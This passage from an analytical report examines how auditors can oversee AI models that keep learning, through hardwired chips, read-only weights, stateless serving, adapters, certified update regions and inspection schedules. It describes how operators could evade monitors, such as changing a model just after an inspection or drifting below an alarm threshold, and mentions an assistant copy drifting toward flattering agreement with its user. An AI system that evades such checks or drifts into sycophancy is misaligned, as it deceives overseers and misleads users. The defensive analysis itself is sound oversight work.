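Inspectors are scarce, and companies mostly admit them on their own terms. An operator could need fewer inspections by building a service in which certain changes can't happen. Nagaraj mentions this option in a single sentence, writing that what lies below the detection floor is out of reach except through an invasive audit or "structural limits on how the model is built". He gives a formula for how often to hold the audits but never returns to the limits, and his final recommendation includes only telemetry and periodic audits.

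Chip makers, computer scientists and regulators have all worked on limits on how a model's weights can change, often for other reasons. These range from the strictest, which fixes the weights in a chip's circuits, to the loosest, which lets the weights change only within a region where somebody has proved that a chosen property holds. A limit that the operator can switch off guards against accidents, such as a training job left running, but gives little protection against deliberate changes by the operator.

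### Weights built into the chip

An ordinary AI chip reads the weights from memory, so the operator can replace a model by loading another file. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the weights into the structure of the chip. Its first product, the HC1, appeared in February 2026 and contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. No software update can replace the built-in model, according to the Russian-language article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). To change the model, the operator needs a new chip, which takes about two months to make.

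Taalas's selling points are speed and cost. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* names slow responses and high costs as the two main barriers to wider use of AI. By the company's own measurements, the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second. In August, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that the chip maker AMD was buying the company. AMD has since completed the purchase, for up to $2.9 billion, but hasn't announced which products will use the technology.

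Weights built into a chip can't drift, because a training program can't overwrite them. But heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that customers can fine-tune the HC1 chip with adapters and adjust how much text it takes in at once. A service could therefore keep learning through an adapter while its 8 billion original weights stayed the same. To rule that out, the operator would need a chip that doesn't accept adapters, or one with that feature permanently disabled.

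The operator also doesn't have to use the chip. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct graphics processors, which can run any model, so one system could contain both. An auditor would still need evidence that customers' answers came from the hardwired chip.

The auditor would also have to test the version of the model on the chip. Taalas stores the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, much coarser than the 16-bit format Meta published. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, their test distinguished even a 4-bit copy of a Llama model from the original every time.

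### Weights on read-only storage

A less demanding approach is to keep the weights where the serving software can't change them. The operator puts the approved file on a read-only part of the disk and records a tree of hashes for it. Whenever the machine reads a block, it recomputes the block's hash and rejects the block if the hash doesn't match the recorded one. Android phones protect their system software this way.

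However, the machine runs the model from a copy of the weights in working memory, which software can alter, so the protection prevents only changes that would survive a restart. Restarting every machine daily from the approved file would keep any change that exists only in memory from lasting more than a day. A product that updated itself every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, would lose its four or five updates at each restart.

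The limit depends on who can approve a file. The machine accepts any file whose tree of hashes carries the right digital signature, so an operator who holds the signing key can approve a different file and restart the machine. If the auditor also has to sign, the operator can't introduce a new version alone.

### Serving that keeps nothing from its users

A product with fixed weights can still learn through text, such as notes saved from earlier conversations. Stateless serving prevents this on the server by deleting everything about a request once the user has the answer.

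Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is an example. It handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's device. As Apple described the design, a server uses the request only to produce the answer and keeps no copy, even in its logs. When a server restarts, it discards the encryption keys for its stored data, so nobody can read any data left on it. Administrators have no remote login that would let them bypass these rules. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and outside researchers can examine that software.

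Apple built the system for privacy, but it also prevents one person's requests from influencing the answers others receive. Cursor couldn't have trained its Tab model on such a system, because it would have had no record of which suggestions users accepted.

A company can still change a stateless service. Apple can release new software, but devices won't trust it until it appears in the public log. Memory can also persist on the user's device, which can store notes and send them with each request. Someone who audited only the servers would miss these notes.

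### Learning confined to an adapter

Some products are useful only if they learn, but their operators can still confine the learning to a small adapter. *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the most widely used kind, reports that this can cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, from 175 billion to about 17.5 million. The method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the four models tested, so confining the learning this way may reduce quality only slightly, if at all.

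Keeping records becomes much easier. At 16 bits per weight, an adapter of this size takes up 35 megabytes. If the operator released a new one every five hours, a year's versions would fill about 61 gigabytes, compared with about 610,000 gigabytes for full copies of GPT-3. The operator can also restore the approved model exactly by removing the adapter.

A small enough adapter could even make outside tests more informative. When a billion weights can change, they can do so in an enormous number of directions without affecting the tested outputs. But a rank-one adapter on a single matrix can have fewer weights than the auditor has token probabilities. The earlier counting argument then no longer guarantees that the weights can change without affecting the tested outputs, except in harmless ways such as doubling one of the adapter's two matrices and halving the other.

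This doesn't remove the detection floor, and adapters were the hardest changes to detect in the TinyChange benchmark. If an adapter had millions of weights, they would also outnumber the probabilities again.

A small adapter can still have a large effect. A single rank-one adapter was enough to misalign a Qwen model. Restricting an adapter's size does little to limit what the model learns, although it does limit where the learning takes place.

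The auditor also needs the operator to keep the adapter separate from the frozen weights. An operator can instead merge a LoRA adapter into those weights and serve the result. This avoids slowing the model down, but the weights in use then no longer match the approved fingerprint.

### Updates kept inside a proven region

To limit behaviour directly, one needs to know how far the outputs can move when the weights move. Suppose somebody has proved that, for all inputs x of limited size,

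| f(θ′, x) − f(θ, x) | ≤ L · r

whenever no weight has moved by more than r. Here θ is the approved list of weights, θ′ is the updated list, f is the output and L is a constant. An operator who caps r then also caps the change in the output, at L times r. This holds for every such input, including those that nobody has tested.

The earlier two-weight model answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and neither weight moves by more than r, the sum in the exponent moves by at most 2r. The curve's steepest slope is a quarter, so the probability changes by at most r/2, which makes L one half. If the change in each weight is capped at 0.1, no probability can move by more than 5 percentage points. To keep every probability within 1 point of its original value, the cap would have to be 0.02.

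In the earlier example, w₂ rose from 0 to 5 without affecting the only canary. Under the cap of 0.1, the training software would have cut w₂ back to 0.1. On the input that the canary missed, the probability of yes would have risen from 50% to 52.5%, instead of 99.3%. The software has to measure each change from the approved weights, not from the latest release, or small steps could again add up.

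Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply this idea to neural networks. They start from a measurable requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the original task, and look for a region T around the current weights in which every possible model meets it:

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ q, for every θ′ in T

φ is the error on an input x whose correct answer is y, the average runs over the inputs the model will face, and q is the highest average error allowed. The operator can then train on any data, by any method, as long as the weights stay in T. In simplified form, the procedure has five steps:

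1. Give each weight an interval around its present value. The intervals together form a box.
2. For each test example, work through the network layer by layer and calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could have for any weights in the box.
3. Assume the worst, with the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible score for every other answer. If the correct answer still wins, every model in the box gets this example right.
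4. Adjust the intervals to make the box as large as possible while enough examples still pass.
5. In later training, whenever an update takes a weight outside its interval, move it back to the nearest end.

In step 2, for example, a unit with an input of 1 and a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 has an output between 1.9 and 2.1. If the next layer multiplies this output by a weight between 1.4 and 1.6, the result lies between 2.66 and 3.36. Doing this for a whole network takes at most about four times as much computation as running it normally.

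The test examples are only a sample, so the model's true average error could be higher than the error on them. If the error on each example lies between 0 and 1, a standard safety margin is

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 examples and a 1% chance, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% accuracy requires 91.5% of the examples to pass. The examples must be new ones that played no part in choosing the box, or the margin isn't valid.

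The model may change constantly inside the region, and an outside test will still miss the smallest changes, but it no longer matters for the certified property whether the auditor notices them. An operator can also re-centre the region on the latest weights without allowing unlimited drift, as long as it proves the original requirement again.

### Agents that must avoid certain actions

Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning could lose its safety training by accident. A guarantee about average accuracy isn't enough when a single mistake by an agent could be serious, so *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) requires a safe choice in every dangerous situation. The agents operate in small grid worlds, such as Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross the ice without falling into a hole.

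The researchers list every position in which some move is unsafe. If such a position has k safe moves, and their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1), the most likely move must be safe. For example, if three safe moves have a total probability above 75%, at least one of them must have more than 25%, while the unsafe moves share less than 25%. The certified region contains only weights for which the safe moves' total exceeds k/(k + 1) in every listed position.

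The agents learned one map, then trained on a second with the holes in different places. The table shows the averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid.

| Training on the second map | Dangerous positions on the first map handled safely | Safe attempts on the first map | Success on the second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
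| Certified region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mishandling about one dangerous position in eight made nine attempts in ten unsafe, presumably because the position lay on the agent's usual route. The certified agents did slightly worse than the others on the second map when the grid grew to eight by eight. In the other world, where agents collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, the uncertified agents also mishandled some dangerous positions but never reached them during the original task.

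The guarantee applies only if the agent always takes its most likely move. An agent that picks moves at random according to their probabilities, as language models usually pick tokens, could still take an unsafe one. The method also needs a complete list of unsafe actions, which is easy to write for a small grid, but nobody could write one for every conversation a chatbot might have.

### How large a model can researchers certify?

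Interval calculations become less precise as networks get deeper and wider, partly because they treat related values as independent. Suppose a unit's output h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later layer subtracts one copy of h from another. The true result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Later layers can widen this range further.

Wide layers limit what can be proved even when the calculation is exact. For example, a unit might add up 10,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its own weight. If every weight moves by 0.001 in a random direction, the sum typically changes by about 0.1. If all the weights move the same way, it changes by 10. A proof has to cover this worst case, so it holds only for very small weight changes, even though ordinary training would rarely come close to it.

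Changes in the early layers pass through the rest of the network, so they loosen the final bounds most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a deep enough network, the certified region will allow almost no change to the early layers but some change to the last ones. Certifying a large model could therefore come close to freezing everything except its final layer.

Their larger experiments adopt that arrangement from the start:

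| Model | Part that could change within the certified region |
|---|---|
| Classifier of handwritten digits, with two small convolutional layers and one further layer | Whole network |
| Anisimov and colleagues' grid-world agents | Whole network |
| ResNet18, a standard image classifier | The classifier at the end |
| Text models from five companies, adapted to detect hate speech | One linear layer added at the end |
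| Text models adapted to judge whether reviews in several languages are positive | One linear layer added at the end |

One of the hate-speech models, from OpenAI, converts a text into 3,072 numbers. A linear layer that uses these numbers to sort texts into two classes has about 6,000 weights. Llama 3.1 8B has over a million times as many. Neither paper certifies changes throughout a language model or covers a model that writes free text.

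The guarantee in these larger experiments also covers only average accuracy, which can stay high while a model gets much worse for a small group. If a hate-speech filter is 95% accurate and the certificate guarantees 90%, an update could misclassify every post in a dialect that accounts for 2% of the posts, and the certificate would still be correct. An operator could certify accuracy on that dialect separately, but would have to think of it beforehand, just as an auditor has to think of the right canaries.

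### Planning a change in advance

A region can be large without allowing useful learning. In the digit experiments, searching for the largest region tended to widen the intervals for weights that hardly mattered and narrow them for weights that a new task would need. A network confined to such a region averaged only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits.

Knowing the next task in advance raised average accuracy on the new digits substantially, to 73%, although results varied widely from run to run. The researchers used a small sample of the new digits to identify the weights the task would need, then took those weights into account when calculating the region. A developer who knows what the next update is for may therefore give up much less accuracy.

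US medical-device law has a procedure for changes planned in this way. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

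Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues read the FDA's approach as allowing planned updates only if the manufacturer can show beforehand that they are safe. In practice, a plan fixes the tests and pass marks in advance, and the manufacturer applies them to each new version. This is much easier than proving something about every possible update, and it works for models of any size. But the tests can miss a harmful effect, and the manufacturer runs them itself.

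The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43, a change isn't a substantial modification, and so needs no new assessment, if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply as it changes.

The Act sets no numerical limit on how much such a system may change, so a lot will depend on how precisely assessors expect providers to describe a change. A provider who writes only that the model will "improve with use" would rule out almost nothing. The article doesn't apply yet, and it covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such.

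European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and are then frozen, and excludes systems that learn in service. The exclusion leaves manufacturers without an agreed way to show that such a system is safe, though it doesn't ban them from building one. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

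### What the limits cost

Any limit that prevents harmful learning can also prevent useful learning. The HC1 appeared in early 2026 with a model from mid-2024, which heise online calls quite old by the standards of the field. Certified regions also take extra computing. In a small two-task test, training took 43 seconds with a certified region and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

Hardwired models also take longer to repair. Cursor's engineers could correct an unwanted behavior in Composer by changing the reward, and have a retrained model in use within hours. If the model had been hardwired, they would have had to wait about two months for a new chip, enough time for nearly 300 of Composer's usual updates. A hardwired model also keeps any fault that the original inspection missed.

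In the meantime, the operator would probably work around the fault by rewriting the system prompt, filtering the answers or adding an adapter. A strict limit on changes to the weights may therefore lead to more changes elsewhere. A model that looks up documents before it answers can also behave differently when somebody edits them.

Goemans and colleagues show how much a system can improve without any change to its weights. One method is to use more computing for each answer, for example by generating many attempts and combining them. In work they cite, a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights used a technique of this sort to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Fast hardwired chips would make this faster. At the speed Taalas claims for the HC1, a hundred attempts of 500 tokens each would take about three seconds.

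Operators can also improve a system by connecting the model to tools and writing better instructions for using them. Goemans and colleagues point out that once someone finds a good combination, others can copy it freely. Evaluators who approve a frozen model on its own may therefore underestimate what a later product built on it can do. A design meant to limit such changes would have to fix the prompts, the tools and the computing used per answer, as well as the weights.

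### Checking that the limit exists

An operator could claim that its weights are frozen when they aren't, so somebody has to verify the claim. If the weights are hardwired into a chip, an inspector would compare the weights in the chip's design with the approved ones and check that the manufactured chip matches the design. Those weights would need no further inspection, but the auditor would still need continuing evidence, such as signed answers, that the service was using the chip.

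Read-only storage and stateless serving depend on software that the operator can replace. An inspector has to examine that software, and attestation can then confirm that the servers are still running it. The inspector has to examine each new release too, though a company may update its serving software much less often than a self-adapting product updates its weights. If the updates go into an adapter, an attested fingerprint can confirm that the original weights haven't changed, but the adapter needs checking after every update.

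For a certified region, somebody with access to the weights and the test examples first has to confirm the proof by repeating the interval calculations. After that, checking a new version only requires comparing each weight with its interval's endpoints, which secure hardware could do without showing the weights to the auditor. The result would be informative because the check fails if even one weight is outside its interval, whereas any weights could pass the stability test that Nagaraj now advises against repeating.

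For a product with 1,750 releases a year, one thorough inspection and 1,750 automatic comparisons would take far less work than 1,750 inspections. The operator would need another inspection only if it wanted to certify a different property or calculate a new region, for instance because the model could learn no more within the current one.

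## How should inspection and design limits be combined?

An operator whose model keeps learning will probably need more than one safeguard. Outside tests take little work but miss small changes, and inspections take days of skilled work. Nagaraj proposes combining the two and gives a formula for how often to inspect. The plan is reasonable but limited, and the formula gives perverse results when its tolerance is set as he suggests.

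### Constant telemetry and occasional inspection

Nagaraj calls the plan the "Dual-Regime Principle" and offers it as a design recommendation, not a theorem. Telemetry and canary tests run continuously. Inspectors also examine the weights directly at intervals, while secure hardware attests that these are the weights in use. The telemetry should make each inspection quicker because inspectors will already know when the model changed and by how much. Nagaraj says they will also know the direction of the change, but his telemetry packets contain only sizes, a hash and a time, so inspectors would have to subtract one saved version of the model from another to find it.

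The operator's duties grow with the importance of an update, in three tiers. For tiny adjustments to the weights, attested hardware automatically sends the hash, the divergence and some measurements of the noise in the learning process. A shift in the training objective, such as a heavier penalty in a loan model for approving people who later default, requires a 24-hour trial alongside the live service. For an entirely new objective, such as maximising profit instead of predicting repayment, the operator must open the full training data to the auditor in a protected environment, supply a proof of stability, and pass an inspection and a human review before release.

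These tiers depend on the kind of update, but Nagaraj's CUSUM alarm, which triggers the trial and the human review, responds only to the update's size. It can therefore miss small updates that add up. Suppose each update moves the outputs by 0.00004 nats, always in the same direction. That is below Nagaraj's allowance of 0.00005 for normal learning, so the alarm's score stays at zero. But divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so after 50 updates the model is roughly 50² × 0.00004 = 0.1 nats from where it began. This exceeds the 0.037 nats in the earlier canary example, where the chance of a yes fell from 90% to 80%. A canary test against the approved version would catch this drift, so its result should also be able to move an operator into a higher tier.

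Stricter duties for larger updates also give an operator a reason to describe a large update as a small one. Nagaraj expects firms to report openly if the penalties for concealment are high enough, and leaves the design of such incentives to future work.

### How often to inspect

The formula for the inspection schedule takes only a few lines. Suppose a hidden drift moves the weights by at most μ a day while the model passes every test. After T days, the weights have moved by at most μT. If the auditor tolerates a total movement of ε, then

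μT ≤ ε, so T ≤ ε/μ

and the number of inspections per day must be at least

f = μ/ε

With a drift of 0.001 a day and a tolerance of 0.03, the auditor has to inspect every 30 days.

This assumes that the drift is always in the same direction. If each day's step went in a random direction, the weights would typically move only about 0.0055 (0.001 × √30) in 30 days, and would take about 900 days to move 0.03. Nagaraj therefore considers the formula conservative.

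The schedule can also be too lenient. Nobody outside the company can measure the speed of a drift that passes every test, so μ is an assumption, and Nagaraj warns that the schedule is only as trustworthy as that number. If the true drift were 0.01 a day, the weights would have moved by 0.3 before the first inspection, ten times the tolerance. The auditor could then use the average speed measured at that inspection, unless the operator had restored the old weights beforehand. An operator could also make the whole change the day after an inspection and use the altered model for nearly a month.

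The calculation also starts again from zero after every inspection, which is justified only if the inspector requires the approved weights to be restored or approves the new ones. If the inspector only checks each month that the weights have moved by no more than 0.03 since the last visit, they could be 0.36 from the approved version after a year.

### A better test should not require more inspections

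Nagaraj suggests setting the tolerance equal to ε*, the largest change that the canary test can miss. With the same drift of 0.001 a day, an ε* of 0.03 again means an inspection every 30 days. Improving the test until ε* is 0.001 would shorten the interval to one day, while a poor test with an ε* of 1 would lengthen it to 1,000 days. In his own simulated classifier, ε* is infinite, so the auditor would never have to inspect.

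Even if ε* were the largest change the test could miss, inspecting when the drift reaches ε*, as suggested, would add almost nothing, because the test would detect any further drift.

The auditor should choose the tolerance first, without reference to the test. If the test's blind spot is smaller than the tolerance, the test is enough for this purpose. If the blind spot is larger, the auditor needs inspections every ε/μ days. A better test can then only reduce the need for them.

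Even then, ε is a distance between sets of weights, and no such distance corresponds to a fixed amount of harm. It would make more sense to start from the harm itself:

T ≤ H/h

Here h is the most harm an undetected change could do in a day, and H is the most total harm the auditor will accept before someone finds the change. This covers both sudden and gradual changes. A more sensitive test lowers h, which allows a longer interval between inspections. If an inspection finds a given fault only half the time, finding it takes two inspections on average, so the auditor should halve the interval.

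Somebody still has to estimate h, but they can do so from facts about the product, such as how many decisions it makes and whether anyone can reverse them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents at banks. It ranks each agent by its autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and its "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from a failure could spread. The bank would set a limit for each type of harm, with hard limits where the harm is irreversible.

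Those hard limits correspond to an H close to zero, which makes the interval T close to zero too. No inspector can visit that often, so the operator needs a design limit to prevent harm that is unacceptable even once.

### How nuclear inspectors handle small losses

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because small amounts of plutonium can go missing within the error of their instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its tolerance on harm, setting it for plutonium at 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. It times its checks by how quickly someone could turn the material into weapon parts, which takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. It plans separately for a sudden theft and for a series of small ones that add up to 8 kilograms.

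The agency's instruments have not always been good enough for this goal. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a critical account from the Union of Concerned Scientists, considers a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. There, 8 kilograms was about 0.1% of the plutonium due to pass through the plant in a year, while measurement errors were around 1%. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate that an annual stocktaking could reliably detect a loss only if it exceeded 246 kilograms. For a time, the agency worked towards a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect, but it seems to have dropped that goal by 1991. Like Nagaraj's use of ε*, the looser goal let the quality of the test determine how much loss was acceptable.

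The agency also uses seals and cameras. If they show that nobody has touched a store since the last measurement, that measurement still holds and inspectors can visit less often, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains. Similarly, a trusted fingerprint on a frozen model keeps an earlier inspection valid, so inspectors can return less often.

When the accounts don't balance, somebody may have to open the equipment. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan couldn't account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium, much of it probably stuck inside the machinery. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment before it could report in 1996 that less than 10 kilograms was still unaccounted for.

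The comparison with plutonium fails in two important ways. Plutonium is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in minutes and leave the original in place. And more missing plutonium means more potential bombs, but a larger change to a model isn't necessarily more dangerous. AI auditors do have one advantage, because a hash identifies a set of weights exactly and no instrument can do that for a tank of plutonium solution.

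### Three invented deployments

The right combination depends on what the product does and how it learns. The three deployments below are invented. Their cost estimates are rough: they assume 48 person-hours per inspection, the average in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, and leave out secure hardware, legal work and negotiating access.

Suppose a hospital pays for a language model through an API and uses it to summarise patients' records. The contract requires the model to stay fixed, but the provider could still fine-tune it, compress it to save money or edit the system prompt. If the provider's telemetry showed no changes, that would be weak evidence, because the provider could be hiding them. The hospital could monitor the outputs itself for about two dollars a year. This would probably reveal an ordinary round of fine-tuning, but not what the fine-tuning had changed in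 the model.

A fingerprint is most useful in this case, because any change in its value would break the contract. It has to cover the system prompt, and the hospital's software has to reject unsigned answers. The provider would need to run the model on secure hardware, which could be expensive. None of the sixteen companies in Abraham and Bucknall's survey gave customers a way to verify which model they were using, so for now the hospital would probably have to rely on its own monitoring.

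The hospital would want one inspection before it started using the model, and another whenever the provider moved to a new version. A sound fingerprint would reveal any change to the weights between versions, so regular inspections would add little. The provider could also keep the weights on read-only storage that accepts only files signed by both the provider and the auditor. This costs little and prevents accidental changes. Building the weights into a chip would be a stronger limit, but if the model turned out to misread drug doses, the hospital might wait two months for a corrected chip.

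Suppose a bank scores 1,000 loan applications a day with a neural network. The bank keeps the main weights frozen but retrains an adapter in the final layer every night on new repayment data. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the 2026 guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Validators at a bank that large would therefore have official guidance for this model, which the hospital's auditors would not have for theirs.

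The main danger is that the model gets worse for a small group of applicants while its overall accuracy holds steady. Every night the validators can run 100,000 past applications, none of them used in training, through the new version and measure the share of decisions that change. By the margin formula used for certified regions, they can be 99% confident that the true share is at most 0.5 percentage points above the measured one, as long as future applicants resemble past ones. For a group that makes up 2% of the applications, or 2,000 cases, the margin is 3.4 points. Nagaraj recommends taking extra test inputs from high-risk areas. Testing 10,000 cases from this group would reduce the margin to 1.5 points.

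Fingerprints would give the bank 365 hashes a year. If an applicant complained, the bank could use them to identify which version had rejected the application, but not to tell whether the decision was fair. Inspecting all 365 versions would take 17,520 hours, or about ten inspectors working full-time for a year.

The harm formula gives a more practical schedule. A change could affect up to 0.5% of decisions, or five a day, even if the nightly count is zero. If the bank is willing to reopen at most 150 cases, it needs an inspection every 30 days, or about 580 hours a year. A file four times as large would halve the margin and double the interval.

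A certified region suits this model because researchers have already certified changes to a final layer. The bank could certify a minimum accuracy for all applicants and for each group it can name, and software could then check each night's weights. Training would take longer, and the adapter might learn less. Inspectors would still have to approve the region and look for groups the bank hadn't thought of, but they could probably come less often than once a month.

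An assistant that learns from each user is much harder to check. Suppose a million users each have an assistant that can send emails and pay bills, with its own adapter and file of saved notes. One copy might gradually come to agree with everything its user believes, and nobody else would see it happen. Monitoring every copy would cost $2.2 million a year, at $2.20 per copy, and would set off constant alarms because every copy changes by design.

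The operator can pool answers from many copies to look for a drift they share. Suppose the approved model answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time. Ten answers from a single copy would measure its accuracy only to within about 9 percentage points. Ten answers from each of 10,000 copies would measure their average accuracy to within about 0.1 points.

A pooled test matters because small changes can add up across copies. Nagaraj's companion paper shows that models that learn under a common influence can each stay within their own limits while the group exceeds its joint limit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also recommends assuming that agents built on the same base model will fail together. But a pooled test could miss a fault in only a few copies, because it would barely affect the average.

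A fingerprint could confirm that the shared weights hadn't changed, but for the adapters it would show only that they had learned something. Inspecting every copy once would take 48 million hours. If a fault affected 1% of copies, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty copy, but inspecting them would still take 14,400 hours, or about a year's work for eight inspectors. The inspectors might also fail to recognise the fault, and they would have to read private notes to look for it.

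Nobody has yet certified a region for a model that writes free text, so the operator would do better to limit the damage. It could freeze the shared weights, keep each user's data out of everyone else's adapter, and let users delete what their copy has learned. The software around the model could require the user's confirmation before any payment or deletion, however the model had changed. Users would be interrupted more often, and an improvement learned from one person would not reach the others. None of these safeguards would reliably detect a copy that gave one user steadily worse advice.

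| | Hospital's frozen model | Bank's nightly adapter | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could change unseen | Weights, compression or system prompt | Decisions about a small group | Each copy, in its own way |
| Telemetry and tests | Reveal most fine-tuning; about $2 a year | Limit how many decisions could have changed; little computing | Reveal drift shared by many copies; 100,000 short answers per round |
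| Fingerprint | Shows whether the model has changed; needs secure hardware | Links each decision to a version; 365 hashes a year | Shows that the shared weights are the same; needs secure hardware |
| Inspection | At approval and for each new version; 48 hours each | Monthly, or less often with a certified region; up to 580 hours a year | Sample of 300 copies; 14,400 hours |
| Design limit | Read-only storage; little cost | Certified region; slower training and perhaps less learning | Frozen shared weights and confirmation of payments; less convenience |
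| Best main safeguard | Fingerprint | Certified region | Limits on actions |
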